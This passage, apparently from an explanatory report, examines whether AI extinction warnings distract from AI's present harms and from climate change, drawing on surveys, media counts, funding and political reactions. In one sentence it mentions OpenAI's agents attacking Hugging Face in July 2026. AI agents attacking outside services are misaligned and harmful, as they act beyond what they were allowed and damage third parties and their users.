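Technology executives are prominent, but so are executives in many other industries who have never warned of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues attribute technology executives' prominence to money and existing power. They agree that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but think they would do so anyway. They add that talk of catastrophe gives governments another reason to regulate now.

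On the third effect, they found little sign in 2024 that companies consistently steered discussion towards the future. Google took an image generator offline because it was producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which is a present harm. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which doesn't fit a strategy of frightening people. This part of the analysis is now dated, because in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly discussing the dangers of future systems. A critic would now find it easier to show that companies direct attention to the future, but not that this crowds out other concerns.

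In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but it is evidence from one state in one year, before Bernie Sanders and others in Congress took up superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". They also reject the second premise because it assumes that whatever attention one issue gains, others lose. Their demand that critics show each causal step is reasonable. Listing a company's warnings beside its misdeeds doesn't show that the warnings helped it get away with them.

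The same demand for evidence applies to those who dispute that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A government that passes five laws on deepfakes might have passed eight if nobody had mentioned extinction, so the five laws don't rule out distraction. These skeptics also accept that some distraction is possible. For example, engineers who worry about bias may want to spend their time cleaning training data, while those who worry about extinction may consider that useless. The strong version of the argument, that talk of extinction substantially displaces work on present harms, therefore lacks evidence, but a weaker version could still be true. Experiments and surveys can test it better than a list of laws can.

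The argument would also have to be changed to apply to climate change. Swoboda and colleagues discuss AI's present harms, which compete with extinction for the time of the same regulators and reporters. Different ministries, scientists and campaigners deal with emissions, so talk of extinction could distract from AI's present harms without distracting from climate change. But if frightening talk did attract investment to AI, the money would pay for data centres and so increase emissions, even if the climate got as much attention as before.

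### The charge of commercial motive

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter. A critic might reasonably read the paper more closely for that reason. Rejecting it on those grounds would be a mistake, because his employer doesn't affect whether the argument about investment is sound.

Critics make the same kind of charge against AI companies on a much larger scale, but disagree about what the companies want. Some think the aim is to sell. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* adds in its headline that the industry does this "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, the investor Steve Eisman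 says that AI companies have nothing to protect them from competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Gebru also speaks of regulatory capture, but according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she thinks the companies want to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company may welcome rules it helped write and resist the rest. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gives some support to this reading. About a week before Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, he suggested that the company might leave the European Union over a law requiring it to summarise the copyrighted material in its training data. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, quoted by Salon, observed that executives who gladly spoke jointly about extinction were far less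 willing to discuss the harm their products were doing.

Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up their rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Each explanation may be true at a different time. But if a warning serves a company's interests whether it goes ahead with the sale or calls it off, then issuing the warning is little evidence that the company is motivated by self-interest.

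Commercial interest affects how much a warning should count as evidence. What matters is how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real:

P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a company would issue a warning with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not, because the publicity is useful either way. The warning is then 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real, so a reader who began with a 5 per cent estimate of the danger should raise it only to about 5.6 per cent. The company's interest makes its warning almost useless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to lower the original estimate.

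Reassurances about AI risk deserve the same skepticism as warnings, since they can also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is building its own models, both oppose a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", is a venture capitalist and an adviser to Donald Trump. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. It is unusual for an industry's leaders to emphasize such dangers, and one possible explanation is that some of them are sincere.

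The motive charge is weakest against people who have no product to sell. Nick Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google before giving his warnings, and Coxon gave up unvested shares. None of this makes their warnings correct. Gebru herself describes the industry as partly made up of "true believers", comparing them to a preacher who says the end times are coming, and people who believe their own warnings aren't lying for money. Coxon had spent three years among colleagues who expected superintelligence soon, and he could have kept that belief when he left the company. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it reveals little about how a superintelligence would behave.

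## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from the other

A warning about one risk can distract people from another, even if the warning is sincere. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing matters, and the first one they named was climate change. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what to focus on, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

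Like the distraction argument, this one assumes that one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. But "attention" can mean the worry a person feels, space in a newspaper, politicians' time, or spending by donors and governments. One of these can run short while the others don't. A woman whose town floods every spring may keep worrying about the climate for years after her newspaper has stopped writing about it.

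The degree of displacement can be written as:

D = loss to climate change ÷ gain to AI

Let D be the amount of attention climate change loses for each unit of attention AI gains. If newspapers publish 100 more articles on AI and, as a result, 100 fewer on climate change, D is 1 and attention is zero-sum. If they publish only 20 fewer on climate change, D is 0.2, and the other 80 AI articles replaced articles on subjects such as sport or crime, or made the newspapers longer. D is negative if attention to AI increases attention to climate change. It is hard to show that AI coverage caused a fall in climate coverage, because climate coverage can fall for unrelated reasons in the same month that AI coverage rises.

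### Worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry reduces older ones. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s, and the recession that began in 2008 seemed to confirm it. Grist (2010) reported that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue.

That finding is weaker than it looks, because a question about the most important issue makes people choose one issue over the others. Suppose 20 people in 100 name the environment, and then 8 of them lose their jobs and name unemployment instead. The environment's share drops to 12 per cent even if all 20 worry about it as much as before. Any poll that asks people to rank AI against climate change has the same problem. Researchers have to measure each worry separately to find out whether a new one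 reduces an old one.

*Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* describes an opposing theory, affect generalization, which predicts that more worry about one threat increases concern about related threats.

The most direct test for AI so far addresses a related question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

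One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Another group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

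Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a problem. "Likelihood" was the chance of the problem occurring within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

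| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
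| Capability, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If that had used up a limited supply of worry, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose, although only one increase was clear enough to rule out chance. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, about 5 per cent of the scale's range. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so the headlines may have slightly reduced perceived impact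 in Britain.

Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Arvind Narayanan had co-written a 2023 article questioning whether extinction from AI was an urgent priority. He called the study a nice paper and admitted that he had been wrong about the argument that concern about extinction distracts from immediate risks. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

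Five headlines are far fewer than people read in September 2026, and weeks of alarm might have a different effect. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The larger limit is that the experiments tested concern about AI's present harms, not concern about climate change. A headline about rogue superintelligence may remind readers of biased software, because both are dangers of AI, but it is much less likely to remind them of climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important other societal issues were, but did not report the results in the paper's main text.

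COVID-19 provides better evidence of how people respond to two separate dangers. It arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to public opinion about the climate, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also used it to test a second hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, which holds that a new issue reduces how much people notice and discuss older ones, even if their worry is unchanged.

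The researchers asked people in the United States, Italy and China what they were paying attention to and what worried them, and tracked Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two dangers tended to rise together. Some people saw a connection between the pandemic and the climate, but this did not fully explain the pattern. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early presentation of the research, reported the same result for terrorism, which has no obvious link to a virus. In the formula, D was above zero for attention but not for worry.

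Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months after lockdown began. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the score fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked to choose the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent said climate change and 33 per cent said COVID-19. When the question was about the threat to the United Kingdom alone, the two were almost level.

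Over the same period people talked about the climate much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of tweets from the United Kingdom in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020, a fall of 56 per cent. Extra tweets about the virus can't explain this fall by themselves, because only about 1.5 per cent of tweets contained the word "covid". If the number of climate tweets had stayed the same, adding that many tweets would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143 per cent.

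A weakness of the British survey is that school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia also took place between its two rounds. These might have increased worry about the climate while the pandemic reduced it, leaving the average unchanged. Evensen and colleagues considered this unlikely, since only 3 per cent of respondents said that they or a relative had taken part in the school strikes, whereas the pandemic affected everyone. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

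Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found evidence on Twitter that COVID-19 took attention from climate change. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), they reported fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and less fear and anger in those that were posted. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the yearly number of climate change tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had gained users. A follow-up with nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), also found less fear and anxiety when the pandemic surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

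The surveys are better evidence than the tweets of how worried people were. If the most anxious people stopped tweeting about the climate because they were busy tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even though nobody had calmed down. Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. The tweets are still good evidence of what people were saying in public, which politicians are more likely to notice than private worry.

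The survey evidence is mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* found that people saw air pollution as less of a risk during the pandemic. Their exposure to it also fell, but this did not explain the change in their opinions.

Worry about a risk may also fade if people pay it little attention for years. CU Boulder (2020) described experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Leaf Van Boven, the psychologist who led the research, said that a risk also seems less dangerous when people are not paying attention to it. A survey taken three months into a crisis could miss such a gradual decline in worry.

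COVID-19 closed schools and killed people's relatives, so it was much more likely to displace worry about the climate than the fears about AI in September 2026 were. If the pandemic hardly reduced that worry, a resignation and a week of alarming headlines about AI probably didn't either. Leah Stokes's complaint that AI was taking up everyone's attention could still be right, because the pandemic did draw attention away from climate change.

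### News space

News about AI could displace news about climate change because a television bulletin has a fixed number of minutes and a website, though it has room for more articles, has a limited number of reporters. A reporter who spends the week on a rogue AI system can't also cover a drought. Evidence of displacement would be less climate coverage in the weeks when AI news was heaviest, after allowing for wars, elections and the weather, or editors moving reporters from one subject to the other.

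The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder tracks climate coverage in 131 newspapers and broadcasters in 59 countries. According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), coverage in 2025 was 14 per cent lower than in 2024 and 38 per cent lower than in 2021, the year with the most coverage on record.

Kamenetz wrote in March 2026 that climate coverage had dropped by roughly half since 2023. MeCCO's yearly figures don't show a fall that large by the end of 2025. Coverage in 2023 can't have been higher than in the record year, so the decline from 2023 to 2025 was at most 38 per cent. The claim became more plausible later. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that newspaper coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. If the rest of the year went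 the same way, coverage in 2026 as a share of the 2021 peak would be:

0.62 × 0.75 = 0.465

That is a fall of a little over half from 2021, and so of no more than that from 2023.

In 2021, while the pandemic was still killing large numbers of people, news outlets published more about climate change than in any other year MeCCO has counted. Editors evidently found room for both subjects, which counts against the idea that news space is zero-sum. Public attention may have been more limited, since ordinary people were tweeting less about climate change at the same time.

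The timing of the decline in 2026 is also evidence against AI as its main cause. Coverage had already fallen 25 per cent before Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8. The fall was steepest early in the year, and MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) puts coverage in March 38 per cent below the previous March. The United States and Israel were then at war with Iran, which gave editors an obvious reason to cover the war instead.

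Climate coverage recovered in the summer. MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026) reports a 19 per cent rise from June to July, when heatwaves and wildfires spread across Europe and North America. Coverage of AI was also growing in July, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By August, climate coverage was only 2 per cent below its level a year earlier. It might have been higher still without the AI news, but these counts suggest that wars and weather affect climate coverage much more than AI news does.

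The pattern also differed by region, with climate coverage in July 2026 up 8 per cent from a year earlier in the European Union and down 32 per cent in Africa. Anyone who blames AI news for lost climate coverage would have to explain why this happened in African newspapers but not in European ones, where record heat had made warming hard to ignore.

Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) says that the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC cut their climate airtime by 35 per cent in 2025. Kamenetz puts their total for the year at 8 hours and 25 minutes, which implies about 13 hours in 2024. It was the third annual cut in a row, so the decline began in 2023, just as AI became a common subject of news.

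That coincidence is consistent with AI taking attention from climate change, but other things changed in the same years. Chase Cain, NBC's top climate reporter, resigned in early 2026, saying he was worn out from fighting to get his stories on air and from having to give some of his airtime to people who lied about the climate. The *Washington Post* made deep cuts to its climate team. Leading Democrats talked about climate change less, which gave political reporters less to cover.

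Some of the fall in coverage may reflect a change of vocabulary rather than a loss of interest. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, James Painter, who studies climate journalism, said that British coverage had dropped mainly because of the news agenda, including a government that was paying less attention to a contested subject. But he added that much British reporting now concerns the country's "net zero" target, and some of those articles never use "climate change" or "global warming", the terms MeCCO searches for.

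Worry about global warming has not obviously declined along with coverage. Kamenetz cites a survey from autumn 2025 in which more than half of Americans were "concerned" or "alarmed" about global warming, and the alarmed group had grown faster than any other over the previous decade. This fits the finding from the pandemic that people can keep worrying about something they hear less about. It also means that article counts are a poor measure of how much the public cares.

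Even if a future count showed AI news displacing climate news, warnings of extinction might not be the cause. Newspapers also cover AI because of share prices, new products and jobs, and that coverage would continue if researchers stopped talking about extinction.

### The political agenda

Politicians can take up fewer issues than newspapers can, since a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. The clearest sign that AI takes attention from climate change would be a climate bill or meeting that officials dropped to make time for AI. The September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi is a poor test, since Trump had other reasons to avoid discussing climate change.

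Climate change has more clearly lost attention in American election campaigns, but AI doesn't seem to be the cause. An ABC News report from August 2026, which appears in Skeptical Science's *2026 SkS Weekly Climate Change & Global Warming News Roundup #36* (2026), found that climate change had become less prominent in Democrats' campaigns because voters said concerns such as affordability were more pressing. Kamenetz describes climate organisers who complain that the climate is no longer at the top of anyone's mind, and activists who, in opposing Trump, have had to turn to defending democracy and civil liberties.

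Climate change has some protection against losing attention that newer issues lack, because governments normally meet every year for a UN climate summit. COVID-19 delayed the summit due in November 2020 by a year, but a pandemic makes large international gatherings dangerous. Alarm about AI does not, so it could not easily delay or cancel a summit. It could still affect how many leaders attend and how much effort they put into their pledges, though these effects would be harder to measure.

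A crisis can also help another cause. In August 2022, after more than two years of the pandemic, the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its largest ever clean energy spending law. Kamenetz thinks COVID-19 helped by showing that people could act on a huge scale against something vast and hard to comprehend. This explanation is speculative, but it is consistent with survey evidence that people who worried more about COVID-19 during the pandemic also tended to support climate policies more, even after researchers allowed for their political views.

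AI policy offers an easier way to examine whether politicians can deal with two dangers at once. In October 2023, a few months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Swoboda and colleagues likewise found that attention to AI's immediate harms had in some cases grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

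Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round-table discussions on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise other harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a sensible reason for one meeting to concentrate on global dangers, but leaving other harms to other meetings only works if those meetings take place and governments act on them.

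Narayanan thinks both the psychological and political versions of the distraction argument have failed. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. Some people who fear extinction from AI think campaigns against bias have hurt the cause of AI safety, because many officials in the Trump administration associate the phrase "AI safety" with those campaigns and now distrust it. Neither effect comes from a shortage of time on the agenda.

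Climate campaigners and AI safety campaigners have fewer chances to help each other in this way, because their causes overlap mainly on data centres. A single bill can require companies to test their models for both bias and dangerous capabilities, but a bill on coal plants has little to do with superintelligence. On issues other than data centres, a politician who wants to lead on both causes has to find time for two separate campaigns, so the good record within AI policy does not guarantee that AI risk won't take attention from climate policy.

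### Money

The total amount people donate isn't fixed, because an alarming danger can persuade them to give money they would have spent on themselves. So although a dollar spent on AI safety can't also pay for a solar panel, growth in AI funding doesn't by itself show that climate work lost money. To show that, a researcher would need to find donors who cut their climate grants when they began to fund work on AI.

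In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance checked whether that spring's alarm about extinction from AI had reduced funding for work on AI's present harms. The researcher sided more with people who fear extinction than with their critics, but used public grant records. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 the League received $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

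The Ford Foundation also increased its support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, from about $333,000 a year under a 2021 grant to $550,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the alarm about extinction. The figures still make it hard to argue that talk of extinction had caused funding for the industry's critics to collapse.

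The same researcher compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and for the people and organisations working on them, and found no clear effect for most subjects. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. But the researcher assumed that no other event had affected both kinds of search, while admitting that this was untrue, and "copyright" covers far more than AI.

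People who think AI and climate change are both grave risks have the most reason to ask whether money for one comes out of the budget for the other. The researcher therefore went too far in dismissing the argument over whether one risk takes attention from the other as a distraction. The researcher reasoned that people who agreed on the size of the risks would also agree on which one deserved attention.

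Climate change has faced a similar complaint from within environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and some people have wondered whether campaigners would have done more good by concentrating on it. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, did not think climate change had distracted from it. He said that rich countries began to care about warming after they had brought air pollution under control, and that poor countries had never forgotten about air pollution. If he is right, climate campaigners drew on resources freed by the progress on air pollution. Work on AI risk can't draw on climate resources in the same way, because the world is far from finished cutting emissions.

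AI safety also receives far less money than the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on cutting emissions. Even if all of it had come out of climate budgets, they would have lost only a small share. The loss could still be serious for a small climate charity that depended on one or two donors interested in both subjects.

According to Kamenetz, the big technology companies have retreated from once-ambitious climate goals, largely because they are betting on AI, which needs a lot of energy. Investment in AI has therefore displaced climate action on a large scale, but the companies would be building data centres even if nobody had warned that AI could cause extinction.

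Warnings about one risk can take resources from another when someone uses a ranking to divide a fixed budget. 80,000 Hours, which has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, announced in 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the risks from advanced AI, while keeping its existing material on other problems available. Its staff have limited time, so the hours they moved to AI came from other work, which could include work on climate change. An organisation that exists to act on such rankings intends to take effort from lower-ranked problems. A newspaper reader, by contrast, can agree that AI is the greater danger and keep giving to a climate charity.

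## Effects on the credibility of both causes

Ranking AI risk above climate change could do harm even if it shifts no funding or media coverage. Listeners might stop believing one or both warnings, and people who would have joined a campaign on AI might take offence and stay away. Commentators have described several ways this could happen, but researchers have tested very few of them.

### Dismissing both causes together

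On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Donald Trump declared himself the "Hoax Buster" in a series of posts on Truth Social. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world are "the same people" who had said climate change would, and that they were now "on to the next one". A week later, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he wrote that these people had once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming", yet "nobody was dead".

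Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump (Stan, 2026, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*). Johnson told reporters that "we've all seen this movie before" (Truthout, *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). He explained that by "hoax" the president meant the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. That is easier to defend than what Trump wrote, but the best-known warnings were not that certain. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent still leaves survival much more likely.

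The two politicians' argument requires only that both groups warned of catastrophe, not that anyone ranked the two dangers. It would have worked just as well if Geoffrey Hinton had never mentioned climate change. A ranking claim fits the argument poorly, since someone who says that AI could end humanity and climate change won't is plainly not one of "the same people". Avoiding rankings therefore doesn't protect campaigners from this kind of dismissal.

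Trump is also mostly wrong about who is worried, if Schliesser is right that the two groups of scientifically literate pessimists barely overlap. Schliesser was giving his impression and had not counted anyone. Bill McKibben belongs to both groups, and the overlap may be larger among people who don't write or campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *FROM CATASTROPHIC TO CONCRETE*, sorted about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries into segments by their attitudes. One segment, the "World Guardians", which they estimate at 31 million people, worries about climate change more than average and sees AI as an additional danger.

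Trump was also trying to link AI fears with the left, though Schliesser thinks many people associate them with the libertarian right. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes a post in which he blamed the AI "hoax" on the "Radical Left". If people accept that label, those worried about AI could lose conservative listeners, as climate campaigners did long ago.

It is too early to know whether the posts changed many minds. A Politico poll published on September 16 found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that more favoured than opposed pausing the development of more advanced models. The poll came out only two days after the first posts, so it mainly shows the public opinion Trump faced when he wrote them. The record is longer for climate change, which he has called a hoax for years. *The wrong apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026) cites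 a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 44 per cent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the highest share Gallup has recorded. Trump's repeated dismissals evidently haven't reduced worry overall, though it may have fallen among his supporters and risen among his opponents.

Climate advocates can also answer him with evidence that AI campaigners don't have. Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* responded to "nobody was dead" with figures from the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health. Heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year over the past decade, and 84 per cent of heatwave days in the past five years would not have happened without climate change. Some of those people would have died in a cooler world too, but the figures still refute the claim that nobody has died. They also undermine Johnson's comparison, because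 the earlier film did not end with everyone safe. AI campaigners have no death toll from superintelligence to cite, so they will find it harder to rebut someone who dismisses both causes together.

### Using one warning against the other

Ranking the two dangers matters more when a speaker tries to make one credible at the other's expense. Coxon went on Fox News and played down the existential risk of climate change compared with that of runaway AI, according to Robinson Meyer of the climate news site Heatmap. This may have been a good tactic, because an audience that distrusts climate campaigners is more likely to listen to someone who clearly isn't one. Coxon's view is also common among people who study existential risk. But viewers who already doubted climate change heard a frightened scientist tell them it was the lesser problem.

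A hostile reply by the climate sceptic John Robson shows how others can reuse a comparison like Meyer's. Meyer had likened the AI companies to the oil company Exxon, whose scientists concluded in the late 1970s and early 1980s that fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects, and whose executives later paid for a campaign to cast doubt on the science. Robson calls this paranoia, but he then uses a difference that Meyer himself had pointed out, that many AI insiders, including Anthropic's leaders, are voicing their fears in public. Robson writes that some might think this makes the risks of AI very real, "unlike those of mild mostly natural warming". Warming is not mostly natural, but his readers can still take AI seriously and treat the ranking as one more reason to ignore climate change.

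Meyer had used the same comparison to rank climate change above AI. He called climate change a "verifiable risk" whose physics was simple enough for Exxon's own scientists to predict the warming with some accuracy, and said that concern about AI rests on "a story about exponential change and runaway growth". Each writer tries to make one danger more credible by casting doubt on the other, so a reader who accepted both writers' doubts would not worry about either danger.

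The writer Andrew Doyle defends Coxon with an argument similar to Robson's. He admits that people will be tempted to put the warnings about AI "on a par with climate alarmists", but answers that these come from researchers with formidable credentials who have built the systems themselves. Trump, however, found it suspicious that the industry was warning about its own work. Stan quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Critics who see a commercial motive in the warnings would nonetheless agree with Trump that the leaders' stated reasons are not the real ones.

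### Offending possible allies

The evidence that ranking offends people who work on climate change is anecdotal. Prideaux writes that her friend's remark about AI hit her "with a punch" and that she felt anger rise. In the same essay she complains about the fossil fuels and river water that data centres consume, so she was not defending AI. A campaign against unchecked AI development could have asked for her support, but the comparison made her argue with its premise.

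No one knows how many others would react as she did. One angry newsletter doesn't show that a movement has lost members, and some climate advocates moved towards the AI cause as the ranking claims multiplied. McKibben wants to stop the technology altogether. Naomi Klein, in her interview with the AI Now Institute, called the fight against unchecked AI development the "most unifying struggle" she had seen in her life. She can agree on plenty with people who fear extinction, provided they don't insist that she accept their order of priorities first.

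Schliesser thinks the separation has already harmed the AI cause by leaving AI safety researchers with strikingly little curiosity about why climate policy has failed, which makes him doubt that they will manage self-improving AI well. He expects the effort to align superintelligence with human aims to eventually run into the same disagreements that have defeated climate policy, over who should pay, what kind of society people want and how much risk they will accept. A ranking claim can encourage this neglect. Hinton's contrast between the two remedies makes it sound as if there is nothing left to learn from climate change, although a pause in AI would also require rival countries to hold back from something profitable.

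### Predictions with dates

Ranking AI above climate change by urgency, unlike ranking it by size, commits the AI cause to a date. If that date passes and nothing has happened, opponents can quote the prediction for decades.

Doyle's example from the climate side is Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that "there will be no humans on Earth by 2026". Few climate scientists would have endorsed this, but Doyle thinks such statements have left people jaded enough to dismiss warnings about AI too. Trump's "twelve years" probably comes instead from press coverage of a 2018 IPCC report, which found that emissions would have to fall by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. As campaigners and their opponents repeated this deadline for action, it turned into a prediction of when people would die.

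The same thing began happening to Coxon's warning within a day. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quoted Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" correctly, but under a headline that allows several more years. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, turned "within a decade" into a specific year. Editors most likely merged Coxon's date with Hubinger's "within the next decade". By 2031, a critic will be able to say that Coxon's deadline has passed, and will accuse any supporter who replies that it is 2036 of moving it.

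Reasonable listeners should not treat survival as a refutation of either man. How far it should count against a forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at p₁ and another at p₂, and everyone is still alive at the end. The odds that the first was right rather than the second should change like this:

odds after = odds before × (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂)

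Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.01 per cent, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years without a catastrophe multiply the odds on the higher figure by 0.9 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.9, so the listener's confidence in it should drop only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. If the first forecaster had said 99 per cent, it should drop to about 1 per cent.

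Few people will do this calculation in 2036, so a forecaster who said 10 per cent may well be ridiculed as much as one who said 99. That is a guess about future audiences, and the record on climate change gives it little support, since worry in Gallup's poll stood close to its peak after decades in which some predictions of doom had failed. Doyle and Trump show that failed predictions give people something to quote, but not that those predictions caused anybody's disbelief.

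Some fears of catastrophe end because researchers settle the question. Schliesser recalls that eighteenth-century astronomers and mathematicians took seriously the possibility that the solar system was unstable. Their work produced new techniques and showed that the planets were steadier than they had feared. He doubts that any discoverable facts could now end the dread of either warming or AI. If he is right about AI, particular forecasters will be embarrassed when their predicted dates pass without a catastrophe, but the argument will remain unresolved.

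### Experiments on putting climate change second

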